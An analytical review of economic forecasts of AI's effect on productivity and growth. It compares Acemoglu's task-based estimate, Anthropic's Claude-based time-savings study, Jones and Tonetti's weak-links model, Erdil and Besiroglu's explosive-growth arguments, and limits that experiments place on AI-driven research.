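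They also replace the 23% with a forecast of how many firms will use AI in their core business by 2034. In their slow scenario AI spreads like electricity, in the medium one like computers and the internet, and in the fast one like mobile phones. For the United States, adoption in 2034 ranges from about 30% to about 60%, and AI adds between 0.4 and 1.3 points a year to labour productivity growth. The faster scenarios also assume better software built on top of the 2023 models, so the speed of adoption accounts for only part of this range. Japan and Italy gain 0.2 to 0.8 points, partly because finance, software and professional services make up less of their economies.

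### Asking an AI system how much time it saves

The highest estimate from this family of methods comes from Anthropic, an AI company. Its *Estimating productivity gains* used the company's own model, Claude, to analyse 100,000 conversations between Claude and its users. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without help and how long it took the user with Claude. On these estimates, the average task would have taken 1.4 hours without help, and Claude cut that time by about 80%. The paper weighted the savings by the wages paid for each kind of work and counted zero for every task that did not appear in the conversations. If the whole economy adopted AI within ten years, these savings would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points a year to TFP growth.

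A saving of 80% is much larger than those found in controlled trials. Anthropic lists trials that found savings of 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and one in which people took longer with AI. The researchers checked Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks of known length. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the true times, against 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But this tests only whether Claude's estimates distinguish long tasks from short ones. Nobody measured how much time the users in the conversations saved. The conversations also don't show the time people spent checking or redoing Claude's work afterward.

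Anthropic (2026) partly addressed this problem in the January edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude. The researchers multiplied each time saving by Claude's success rate on the task, which was about two thirds for college-level work in the chat product. This lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 for people using that product and to 1.0 for businesses that connect their software to Claude directly.

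They then dropped the assumption that savings on separate tasks simply add up. If the tasks that AI does not speed up hold back the rest of a job, the estimate falls further, to between 0.6 and 0.8 points. If workers can shift their time towards what AI does best, it rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points, before any correction for failures. So this assumption, on which the researchers had no direct evidence, affects the estimate more than the correction for reliability does.

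### The estimates side by side

Published figures are easy to confuse because they may measure TFP or labour productivity, over a year or a decade. Labour productivity normally rises by about one and a half times as much as TFP. The table also includes the Congressional Budget Office, which makes economic forecasts for the American Congress. According to Third Way's *How will AI impact the federal budget*, the office assumed in February 2026 that AI would add 0.1 points a year to TFP growth. The table also covers the OECD team's earlier and later work, *Miracle or Myth* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2024) and *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026). *Aggregate Productivity Gains* covers 65 American industries.

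| Estimate | TFP, points per year | Labour productivity, points per year | Approximate total after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | at most 0.07 | about 0.1 | TFP 0.66% |
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 | – | TFP 1% |
| Arnon | 0.2 at the peak in 2032 | – | TFP 1.5% by 2035 |
| *Miracle or Myth* | 0.25 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 | TFP 2.5% to 6% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from tasks | 0.68 | – | TFP 7% |
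| Filippucci and colleagues, 2026 | up to 0.9 | – | TFP up to 9% |
| Filippucci and colleagues, 2025, for the US and UK | – | 0.4 to 1.3 | Labour productivity 4% to 14% |
| Aghion and Bunel, from history | – | 0.8 to 1.3 | Labour productivity 8% to 14% |
| Anthropic, 2026, corrected for failures | – | 1.0 to 1.2 | Labour productivity 10% to 13% |
| Anthropic, first estimate | 1.1 | 1.8 | Labour productivity 20% |

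Aghion and Bunel base their historical estimate on earlier technologies rather than on tasks. Labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points when electricity spread through Europe in the 1920s, and by 0.8 points in the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. They assume AI will raise growth by about as much as one or the other.

The range of estimates matters a great deal to a finance minister but much less for the compressed transition. Most of the higher estimates are similar to the gains from the information technology boom, which added about 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to American labour productivity, according to figures that Filippucci and colleagues cite. MacAskill and Moorhouse's scenario of a century of progress in a decade would require TFP to grow by about 13% a year.

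### Redoing the sum

Critics often attribute Acemoglu's small estimate to his use of data on early AI systems. Putting larger numbers into his formula tests how much of the result this explains. Each row below uses his labour share of about 53%.

| Inputs | Exposed | Profitable | Labour saving | TFP gain over ten years | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's own | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.66% | 0.07% |
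| Arnon's exposure | 40% | 23% | 27% | 1.3% | 0.13% |
| Cheaper computing | 20% | 50% | 27% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| Aghion and Bunel's saving | 20% | 23% | 40% | 1.0% | 0.10% |
| All three changes | 40% | 50% | 40% | 4.3% | 0.4% |
| Very capable AI | 60% | 80% | 80% | 20% | 1.9% |
| All labour becomes free | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53% | 4.4% |

Changing any one input has a limited effect on the estimated gain, but the effects multiply, so three defensible changes together raise it more than sixfold. Estimates of 0.66% and 7% therefore both depend on getting all the inputs right at once.

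The critics are right that the inputs are old. One of the two experiments behind the 27% used the original version of ChatGPT, and the exposure ratings describe what people expected of language models in 2023. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks how many such ratings from 2018 would have included graphic design and creative writing, which were near the top of the list a few years later. AI agents have since improved quickly on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects, so the share of tasks that AI can do has very likely risen above its 2023 level.

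In July 2024, The Irish Times' *Doubts creep in that generative AI can reverse stagnation of western productivity* (2024) raised the question of whether AI could make ageing countries more competitive. Acemoglu answered that it would have to automate roughly 40% of a typical worker's tasks. His own estimate for the decade is 4.6% of tasks by value. The "very capable AI" row corresponds to 48%, which is above his threshold, but automation at that level still adds less than two points a year.

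In the last row, AI does every task in the economy and labour costs nothing, yet the formula gives a one-off gain of only 53%. MacAskill and Moorhouse's century in a decade needs a gain of 250%. Hulten's theorem is unsuitable for a change that large, but even an exact calculation of the same saving would only slightly more than double TFP. So no inputs, however optimistic, could make this kind of calculation produce a compressed transition. It measures how much cheaper today's output could become, whereas people who expect a compressed transition are mostly forecasting new inventions and far more machines.

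### What Acemoglu leaves out, and why

In Acemoglu's model, AI can raise productivity by taking over tasks from people, helping people with tasks they keep, improving machines at tasks they already do, and creating new tasks. His estimate counts only the first two effects.

Acemoglu leaves out gains from improving machines on tasks they already perform, because generative AI affects different tasks from the ones that robots and earlier software took over. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* replies that companies already use transformers, the design behind chatbots, to train robots, steer cars and detect card fraud. It adds that much of the growth of the second industrial revolution came from improving processes that machines already performed. The economists Jones and Tonetti give a theoretical reason to take this seriously. A firm switches from a worker to a machine when their costs are equal, so the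 switch itself saves nothing and the gain comes later, as the machine improves. A single cost saving measured soon after the switch would miss most of that gain.

Acemoglu discounts new tasks and products because some of them will be harmful, such as designing algorithms to manipulate people online. He calculates that such manipulative products could add 2% to GDP while making people 0.72% worse off. The critique objects that he draws these numbers from research on social media and counts no good new tasks against the bad ones, although his own earlier work gave new tasks a central role in raising wages. Harmful products are also a reason to expect a smaller gain in welfare, but they don't make the effect on GDP smaller, and they could still transform society.

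The most important omission for the pivotal-century thesis is research. Acemoglu grants that AI could change the process of science but thinks large advances of this sort are unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their figures and say their estimate may therefore be a lower bound. The omission matters because AI that produces ideas could raise the growth rate of productivity for as long as it keeps producing them, whereas adopting AI for existing tasks raises only the level of productivity, and growth returns to its old pace once every firm has adopted it.

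Acemoglu's judgement is more reasonable over a decade than it may sound. Aghion and Bunel give the example of GNoME, an AI system that has proposed large numbers of new materials, which people still have to test in a laboratory. A material or drug that AI suggested in 2027 might therefore do little for GDP by 2034. Acemoglu's judgement is much less reasonable for AI research, where the product is software and AI companies can use each improvement immediately.

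Jonathan Haskel, an economist at Imperial College London, and his co-authors have tried to include AI's role in innovation by extrapolating from recent investment in software, software research and other intangible assets. According to MS2Discovery's *Distinguished visiting speaker AI as an innovation*, the notice for one of his talks, their central estimate is that AI adds as much as one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. Including innovation therefore doesn't necessarily produce a huge estimate. But the extrapolation assumes that AI will help inventors about as much as earlier software did, which the two camps dispute.

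Including some of the omitted factors would lower the estimates. Aghion and Bunel worry that a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep innovative rivals out. They think something similar happened after 2005, when the gains from the internet faded. Arnon notes that he ignores changes in product quality, which AI could make worse. But Anthropic acknowledges that a list of existing tasks also cannot capture what firms gain by reorganising.

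### What a ten-year estimate says about a century

These calculations support the conclusion that AI would not have brought a compressed transition if it had stopped improving in 2023, or even in late 2025, and people who expect a rapid transition should accept this. At best, it would have given rich countries a decade or two of good productivity growth. Forecasters who expect more have to expect it from systems much more capable than the ones economists have measured, so their case depends mostly on the arrival premise.

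Arnon extends his projection to 2075, when TFP is 3.7% higher than it would have been without AI. He assumes that AI saves more on each task as the decades pass and that the affected share of the economy grows from about 10% to 15%. But he counts only the tasks that people in 2023 thought a language model could do, so extending such estimates over a longer period does not make them forecasts for the century. A similar projection from 1975, based on the tasks computers could do at the time, would have left out the web, the smartphone and AI itself.

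Productivity data over the next few years can show whether Acemoglu's inputs were too low, but not whether AI will later automate research, because that would be a different process with a different starting date. Even if his estimate is right for the decade to 2034, MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed decade could still begin in 2035.

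## Why unautomated tasks can hold back the whole economy

Hulten's theorem works for small cost savings, but people who expect a compressed transition think whole categories of work will become almost free. How much that would add to output depends on the work that stays expensive. An economy with unlimited free software still needs people to wire houses and look after small children. If nobody finds a faster way to do those things, they may limit how fast the rest of the economy can grow.

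### Weak links and Baumol's cost disease

A *weak link* is an essential task whose slow improvement limits total output, however much other tasks improve. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 because the O-rings, rubber seals in its rockets, had become brittle in cold weather. Better engines or computers would not have saved it. The economist Michael Kremer named his 1993 O-ring theory of economic development after these seals.

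*Baumol's cost disease*, named after the economist William Baumol, is the effect of weak links on prices and jobs over time. Suppose a town has 100 workers, and its people always want one shirt for every haircut. Fifty workers sew shirts, fifty cut hair, and each finishes one a day, so the town gets 50 of each. Then a machine lets every shirt-maker produce ten times as many. About nine people can now make all the shirts the town wants, the other 91 cut hair, and output rises by roughly 80%. A second machine multiplies each shirt-maker's output by ten again, but only eight more people are free to become barbers, and the town's output rises by 9%. Even if making shirts took no labor, the town could never have more than 100 haircuts a day.

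A haircut used to cost as much as one shirt and now costs as much as 100, although the barbers work as they did before. The town spends nearly all its money on haircuts. Aghion, Jones and Jones applied this idea to AI and suggested that growth may depend less on what people are good at than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

Computers are the usual historical example. Charles Jones points out that a desktop computer has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. This is good evidence that one input can become vastly cheaper without transforming growth. It is weaker evidence about AI, because computers took over a limited range of tasks, while the compressed transition would involve machines taking over nearly all of them.

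### A model built from tasks

Jones and his Stanford colleague Christopher Tonetti have put numbers on the argument. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the American economy as a long list of tasks. If Y_i is how much of task i gets done and α_i is its importance, then total output, leaving out a general productivity term, is

Y = [Σ α_i × Y_i^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

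Here σ is the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If σ were above one, an economy short of nurses could get by with more software. When σ is below one, every task is essential, and output stays finite even if all tasks but one become unlimited. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3 in their draft of March 2026, the version described here unless another is named.

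Firms give each task to people or machines, whichever is cheaper, and the gain from a switch comes only later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti used this to split up past TFP growth:

TFP growth = improvement from people and other sources + capital's share of income × (machines' rate of improvement − people's)

For American private business since 1950, the numbers are roughly 1.2% = −0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6%. So people have barely got better at any given task, while machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti illustrate the first point by asking how much better a college graduate today would be than one from 1950 at inverting a matrix without a computer.

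They then calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did. The economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth up to 2023. Like the town's second shirt machine, better machines for the tasks already automated by 1950 would have added little.

### Making part of the economy free

Before simulating the future, Jones and Tonetti worked out an extreme case in which AI makes some tasks infinitely productive and nothing else changes. If one divides the sum in the formula through by today's output, each task's term equals its share of total cost, so the terms add up to one. When σ is below one the inner exponent is negative, which means that unlimited output of a task shrinks its term to zero. Take away tasks with a combined share s, and the remaining terms add up to 1 − s. Output therefore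 rises by a factor of

gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of American GDP. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between software and the rest of the economy, is 0.5, infinitely productive software would multiply output by 1/0.98, a gain of 2%. If σ is 0.3, the gain is 0.9%, less than the economy grows in an ordinary year.

Cognitive labour accounts for a much larger share of GDP. Workers earn about two thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for work that someone could do remotely at a computer. Putting s = 1/3 and σ = 0.3 into the formula gives 1.5^0.43, or 1.19, so output would rise by about 19% if AI did all of that work, instantly and without limit. Jones also reaches 19% in a later article that Conversable Economist summarises, but there he assumes that cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs. That result requires a σ of 0.2, so the later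 article assumes that weak links limit output more than he did in March.

Suppose AI takes over 95% of tasks and the last 5% always need a person. Output rises by a factor of 20^0.43, or about 3.6. After that, growth falls to the pace at which people get better at the remaining tasks, which Jones and Tonetti put at 0.5% a year. Their examples of work that people will probably still do for several decades include sitting with a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class.

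Whether a 3.6-fold rise counts as explosive depends on how long it takes. Growth would average 30% a year only if the rise happened within five years. Spread over thirty years, it comes to 4.4% a year, which would be remarkable for a rich country but far short of a century of progress in a decade.

All these results are very sensitive to σ:

| σ | Free software (2% of GDP) | Free cognitive labour (a third of GDP) | 95% of tasks automated | 95% automated, and freed workers move to the other 5% |
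|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +0.5% | +11% | 2.1-fold | 42-fold |
| 0.3 | +0.9% | +19% | 3.6-fold | 72-fold |
| 0.5 | +2% | +50% | 20-fold | 400-fold |
| 0.7 | +5% | +158% | 1,100-fold | 22,000-fold |

The last column rests on a point from *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, by Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch AI. They derived the same formula for a fixed amount of work on the remaining tasks, and then let people move into those tasks. Jones and Tonetti's worked cases leave out this movement, so the people whom AI replaces in effect stop working. In the town of shirts and haircuts, output would not have risen at all if no shirt-maker could learn to cut hair. If everyone moves into the last 5% of tasks, each task gets twenty times as many workers, and output rises by a further factor of twenty.

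This makes a very large difference, and the true figure is presumably between the two columns. A redundant accountant could help in a kindergarten fairly soon but would need years of training to rewire a building safely. For cognitive labour the correction is smaller. If displaced office workers doubled the amount of manual work done, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be about 48% instead of 19%.

The biggest numbers in the table also assume infinite productivity. Erdil and Besiroglu warn that even with full automation, output could rise at most tenfold if AI supplied only nine times as much input as people now do on every task. They estimated in 2023 that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers.

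### Two simulations

Jones and Tonetti's simulations let workers move between tasks and also include research. A fixed share of output funds research, which produces new ideas. These ideas improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines then take over more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this loop a flywheel. The weak links and the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas work against it.

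Nobody knows whether machines will eventually do every task, so Jones and Tonetti ran three versions of each simulation. In one, machines take over everything by some date. In another, 3% of tasks always need people. In their baseline, the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it.

The first simulation assumes that AI continues the historical pattern of American private business. Growth in income per person rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth. The simulation's three versions differ in whether the last few tasks can be automated, but their results are indistinguishable for about 75 years, so on this path the difference has no practical effect over that period. Much later, growth explodes if machines do everything, but sinks towards 0.5% a year if 3% of tasks stay human.

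Jones and Tonetti assumed in their second simulation that the whole economy starts to behave like the computer industry, where machines have improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2% a year, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks can never be automated. Infinite income is a sign that the equations no longer describe anything real, but growth would be extremely fast well before that. The simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at double its historical rate, so its dates matter less than the time the explosion takes, which is a little under forty years.

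Jones and Tonetti stress how slow this is for such an extreme assumption. People who expect a rapid transition could equally stress how fast growth becomes. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May, Jones (2026) gives a newer run called "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the rule of thumb that computer chips double in power every couple of years. Income is 3.2 times its old trend in 2040 and 23.5 times in 2050, so income itself rises roughly ninefold in ten years. At 2% a year, that would take 111 years. The best-known model of weak links therefore contains a compressed decade, after two decades of more moderate acceleration. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020, and adds that harms could come sooner than benefits.

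The gap between the two simulations comes down to the strength of the flywheel, which Jones and Tonetti call Φ. In their baseline version it is approximately

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate/(1−σ)) / growth of total output

The automation rate, the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, is about 1.7% in private business and 4% in computing. If people improve at 0.5% a year and output grows at 3%, Φ is close to 1 for business and close to 2 for computing. Growth explodes if Φ is above 1, but settles at Φn/(1−Φ) if Φ is below 1, where n is population growth.

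The more exact value of Φ for private business is 0.95, which gives long-run growth of 19% a year if the population grows at 1% (n). That is an odd result for a sceptical model, and it depends heavily on the inputs. Growth would be 9% if Φ were 0.90, and would have no limit if Φ were a little above 1. If the population stopped growing, the same formula would give no long-run growth. The slow start is therefore a much more robust finding than anything the model implies about the distant future.

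### Asking ChatGPT about 1950

Jones and Tonetti label their draft preliminary, and in their January draft they called their measurement of automation the key "weak link" in their results. No statistical office records what share of tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches the web and writes reports, to list 100 or more essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. Its estimates for private business average 33% in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

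Their sensitivity tests support that. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, the minimum gap between how fast machines and people improved would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. People and other sources could then account for 1.1 of the 1.2 points of TFP growth, and the claim that automation drove most past growth would have almost no support. Changing the elasticity does less to weaken the claim. The gap is at least 2.2 points with σ at 0.1 and at least 6.2 with σ at 0.5.

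Jones and Tonetti ran these tests on the history but not on the simulations. This is unfortunate because the automation rate also determines whether the formula for Φ gives slow growth or an explosion. Other inputs are judgement calls. They chose the 0.5% for human improvement "via introspection". They also assume that the tasks firms automate next take at least as much labour as the average remaining task. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as chess, tends to be easy for machines, and vice versa. Their list of tasks is fixed, so inventions can improve how people and machines do existing tasks but cannot add new ones.

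The results have moved from draft to draft in 2026:

| Version | Historical pattern: income above trend in 2040 | Historical pattern: income above trend in 2060 | Computer-like economy: growth in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January draft | 4% | 19% | – |
| March draft | 3% | 13% | 9.6% |
| May slides | 4% | 15% | 13.0% |

The share of past growth that Jones and Tonetti attribute to automation has changed more. They put it at essentially all in January and 87% in March. At a February talk summarised in Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), they put it at around half, though they may have been using a different measure. The slow path's income gain for 2040 has stayed at 3% or 4% across drafts.

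### How low is the elasticity?

Nobody has measured σ directly. Economists have mostly estimated how easily capital replaces labour in whole industries, which is related but not the same. Jones and Tonetti cite estimates from 0.3 to 0.7, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range from 0.45 to 0.87. Free cognitive labour raises output by about as much as a decade of ordinary growth at the bottom of those ranges, and more than doubles it near the top.

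Jones and Tonetti argue that all these estimates are upper limits for σ. When machines get cheaper, firms use more of them on tasks that are already automated and also start using them for new tasks. Both responses appear in the industry figures as capital replacing labour, but only the first depends on σ. The argument is good and favours the sceptics, but it does not establish how far below the industry estimates σ should be.

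They also point to the share of business income that goes to owners of computing equipment. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computers are everywhere. If more computing could easily replace other inputs, the share should have risen.

But the fall is too small to give a precise estimate of σ. With σ at 0.3 and a fixed list of tasks, even a tenfold rise in computing relative to total output would have cut the share by more than 99%, but it actually fell by about 30%. Jones and Tonetti's model can explain the difference, because firms kept finding new tasks for computers, which pushed the share back up. In that case the fall is the net result of two large, opposing effects, so it is evidence that σ is below one but only weak evidence for 0.3 over 0.7.

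### Can AI go after the weak links?

Some critics accept the logic of weak links but doubt that the past is a guide to how long they last. Dominic Coey responded to the January draft in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (March 2026). He observes that there is nothing particularly "AI" about the model, and that its parts would have been familiar to a growth economist ten years earlier.

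Coey first objects that research in the model is untargeted, because a single stock of ideas makes machines better at every task at the same pace. Real companies would aim their research at the tasks that limit output, since customers pay most for those. That must be right to some extent, but nursing, teaching and building have been expensive for generations, so inventors already had good reason to speed them up. The historical automation rate already reflects those efforts, including the failed ones. Coey's objection would change the forecast much only if AI made targeted research more successful than it used to be, not just more profitable.

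Coey also suggests adding digital workers to the model as a third way to do any task, next to people and ordinary machines. Companies could copy them as fast as they could pay for computing, which would relieve the main drag on growth, the slow increase in the number of human workers. But the machines in Jones and Tonetti's model can already multiply through investment, so digital workers would change the result only if they could do the weak-link tasks. If they could not look after toddlers, for example, making more copies would not ease a kindergarten's staff shortage.

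Coey's doubts about the model's constants are harder to answer. Jones and Tonetti based their formula for how research produces ideas on decades when people did the research. AI may make it easier to find and combine earlier work, or to choose which experiment to run, which would make the old constants wrong. The model also has no separate category for ideas about AI, so it cannot represent AI that specifically speeds up its own improvement. It also treats people and machines as substitutes in each task, but an electrician with a good AI adviser might rewire a building faster. Coey concedes that "it takes a model to beat a model", and he does not estimate how much these objections would change the results.

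In July 2026, after hearing Jones speak, Peter McCluskey, who writes the blog Bayesian Investor, predicted growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. He expects robots that can do general physical work about as well as a typical person by around 2030, and thinks this accounts for nearly all of the disagreement. He says Jones's model should produce similar growth to his prediction with McCluskey's dates for automation. He also thinks the long historical trend broke about a decade ago, when AI systems began to carry over what they learned from one task to another, and that Jones's data end too early to show the break.

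McCluskey also argues that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, which goes too far. He expects weak links such as energy to remain after 2030, and the elasticity would then determine how tightly scarce energy limits output, just as it does for scarce labour now. But people can build more power stations much faster than they can raise more workers.

The weakest part of his case is the date. His evidence is mostly about mental work, especially measurements by METR, a research organisation, of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. He claims that the trend carries over to physical tasks, citing research on robot dexterity. Jones points instead to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than twenty years after the American government's driverless races of 2005. Neither man can settle the date with a growth model, because in both models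 the user chooses when machines become able to do the work.

### Erdil and Besiroglu's odds

Erdil and Besiroglu instead ask what standard growth theory predicts if AI can do nearly everything, and then look for anything that might prevent that outcome. Their main argument is that AI would let extra output pay for more workers, restoring the feedback loop that Davidson described.

Estimates for the American economy suggest that a 1% rise in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32%. Growth then keeps accelerating if a 1% increase in all the physical inputs that people can accumulate, including AI workers, raises output by more than 0.68%. Most economists would put that increase in output close to 1%, well above the threshold.

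Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that cheap digital workers could raise economic growth above 30% a year, even without any new ideas. They estimate that a digital worker would cost about $15,000, based on 2023 hardware prices and estimates of how much computation the human brain performs. At that price, an economy that invested a fifth of its income would grow that fast. If the brain performs ten times as much computation, which is also a plausible estimate, the result no longer holds at 2023 prices, though hardware has been getting cheaper. The calculation leaves out the cost of robot bodies.

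They then rated nine reasons why explosive growth might not happen. "Unlikely" means they give the objection a 10% to 33% chance of blocking such growth, and "very unlikely" means 1% to 10%.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | Unlikely |
| Automation takes many decades | Unlikely |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use without supervision | Unlikely |
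| Statistics fail to record the growth | Unlikely |
| Research turns out to be harder than expected | Very unlikely |
| Customers insist on human providers | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | Very unlikely |
| Fundamental physical limits | Very unlikely |

Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the review, lists the strongest objections as regulation, automation that takes a century or more, and the difficulty of making AI do what its users intend. Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI that can do nearly all tasks is developed. They consider odds below 20% unreasonably low.

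Erdil and Besiroglu's even odds are higher than their separate ratings suggest. If each "unlikely" objection has a 20% chance of succeeding, each "very unlikely" one has a 5% chance, and all are independent, the chance that none succeeds is only about 27%. They reply that if one objection fails, the others tend to fail too, because intelligence that is very good at getting around obstacles will get around most of them, and because several objections require the same low σ. That is plausible, but it makes much of their confidence depend on a guess about how powerful intelligence is. In a 2023 reply to their review, the Foundation for American Innovation judged such work useful as a thought experiment but limited in method.

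They are also inconsistent about weak links. If customers insist on people for a quarter of all tasks and σ is one third, output still rises eightfold, which they consider enough for explosive growth if it takes less than a decade. But when they discuss supervision of unreliable AI, they use the same two numbers and say explosive growth might well fail to occur. An eightfold rise over ten years is 23% a year, below their own 30% threshold, so their second conclusion seems better. They consider both numbers too pessimistic, but Jones and Tonetti's σ is even lower.

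Erdil and Besiroglu agree with Jones and Tonetti that, with weak links, automation adds little to growth at first and a great deal at the end, because the last tasks to be automated are the ones that were holding back all the others. The two pairs disagree about how long the slow early phase lasts. Erdil and Besiroglu think it implausible that eighty years could pass between AI's first visible effect on the economy and full automation, and regard thirty to forty years as the slowest likely case. Jones and Tonetti's computer-like economy explodes after just under forty years. On their historical path, growth has barely changed by 2075. Erdil and Besiroglu rate that kind of long delay as unlikely, which on their scale means a probability of up to one in three.

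## Limits set by experiments, energy and construction

Some weak links are physical processes rather than jobs. Cell cultures take time to grow, and the concrete for a power station takes time to set, however clever the engineers are. MacAskill and Moorhouse tried to allow for such delays when they estimated whether AI researchers could produce a century's worth of technology in a decade.

### How much research a compressed century needs

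*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, compares the growth of human and AI research effort. Total human research effort grows by about 4% a year. The effort that AI systems could supply grows about 25-fold a year, because the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year while the stock of chips for running models grows about 2.5-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, which is true of the yearly percentages (2,400% against 4%). Measured by the number of doublings per year, which is a fairer way to compare growth rates, it is about 80 times faster.

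The difference matters little while AI does only a small part of the world's research. But once AI's total effort matches that of humans, the combined effort grows nearly as fast as AI's. They describe a slow case and a fast case for the ten years after that point. In the slow case, training runs have stopped getting bigger and AI research effort grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold over the decade. In the fast case, that effort keeps growing 25-fold a year.

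Progress would grow much less than effort, because researchers find the easiest ideas first and often duplicate each other's work. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold over the decade to produce a century of progress. A simple version of the standard growth model gives nearly the same number:

growth rate of technology = constant × R / A^β

Here R is research effort, A is the level of technology and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If effort growing at 4% a year has produced TFP growth of 1.25%, β is about 3.2. Growing ten times as fast requires ten times the effort at the outset. After a decade at that rate, A is 3.5 times as high, so maintaining the rate requires a further increase in effort of about 55 times (3.5^3.2). Effort must therefore reach about 550 times its original level, before any allowance for duplicated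 work.

They then add a margin for the physical side of research. They round the requirement up to 1,000-fold and suppose that experiments and equipment raise it by another factor of ten, to 10,000-fold. Even their slow case supplies a thousand times more than that. (In one passage they put the slow case at ten billion-fold, which would leave still more room.)

This margin is the weakest part of the calculation because it depends on the assumption that enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If some experiments are essential, a ten-million-fold rise in AI effort might speed up research only a few times over. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that extra AI labour would become less and less useful without more laboratories and equipment, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

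### Amodei's limits on intelligence

Amodei approaches the problem by asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from training more pilots. He lists five things that could similarly limit the value of more intelligence:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells, animals and machinery work at a certain pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
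- **Data.** Particle physicists already have more theories than they can test, because accelerators produce too little of the right evidence.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can now.
- **People.** Laws, habits and the duty not to harm anyone rule out some shortcuts.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a chip can hold only so many transistors before it becomes unreliable.

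Amodei expects these limits to restrict AI heavily at first and less later, as AI finds ways around them. For example, AI might invent a test on cells that replaces a test on live animals, or help physicists build a bigger accelerator.

### Waiting for experiments

In biology, growing cells takes days or weeks, animal experiments take months, and studies in people take years, or decades if the outcome is long-term. Suppose a discovery needs eight rounds of animal tests, each lasting three months and depending on the one before. The work takes two years. A thousand extra laboratories would let a thousand more such projects run at the same time, but would not make any of them faster.

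Amodei thinks that most important discoveries in biology do not depend on such long chains. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, drives more than half of the field's progress. Many of these discoveries could have come earlier. Scientists knew about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that talented researchers have been scarcer than experiments, and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. But he doubts that it could fit a century of biology into a year, because experiments impose an "unavoidable constant delay" and too many would have to succeed at the first attempt.

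His examples are all ideas that worked. Many others presumably looked just as promising until someone tested them, so a history of successes probably understates how much biology has depended on experiments. A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a forum thread about the essay, by contrast doubts that anyone can be confident most of these delays are unavoidable, given that AI could put more thought into the problem than our civilisation has ever put into any topic.

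MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest several ways around these limits. AI could reanalyse old data, and in fields such as materials science and pharmacokinetics (the study of how a drug moves through the body) it could often simulate an experiment instead of running it. When a real experiment is necessary, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of research labour to choosing and designing the best one. People, and later robots, could also run many more experiments in parallel. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) argues more modestly that AI can compare a hypothesis with far more past results than any scientist could read, and so improve the next experiment.

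Choosing better experiments is the most convincing of these replies, because it needs no new equipment and works even if each experiment takes as long as before. Simulation is less certain to help where it is needed most. Researchers can trust a simulated liver only after checking it against real ones, and they tend to have the least data about the parts of biology they understand worst.

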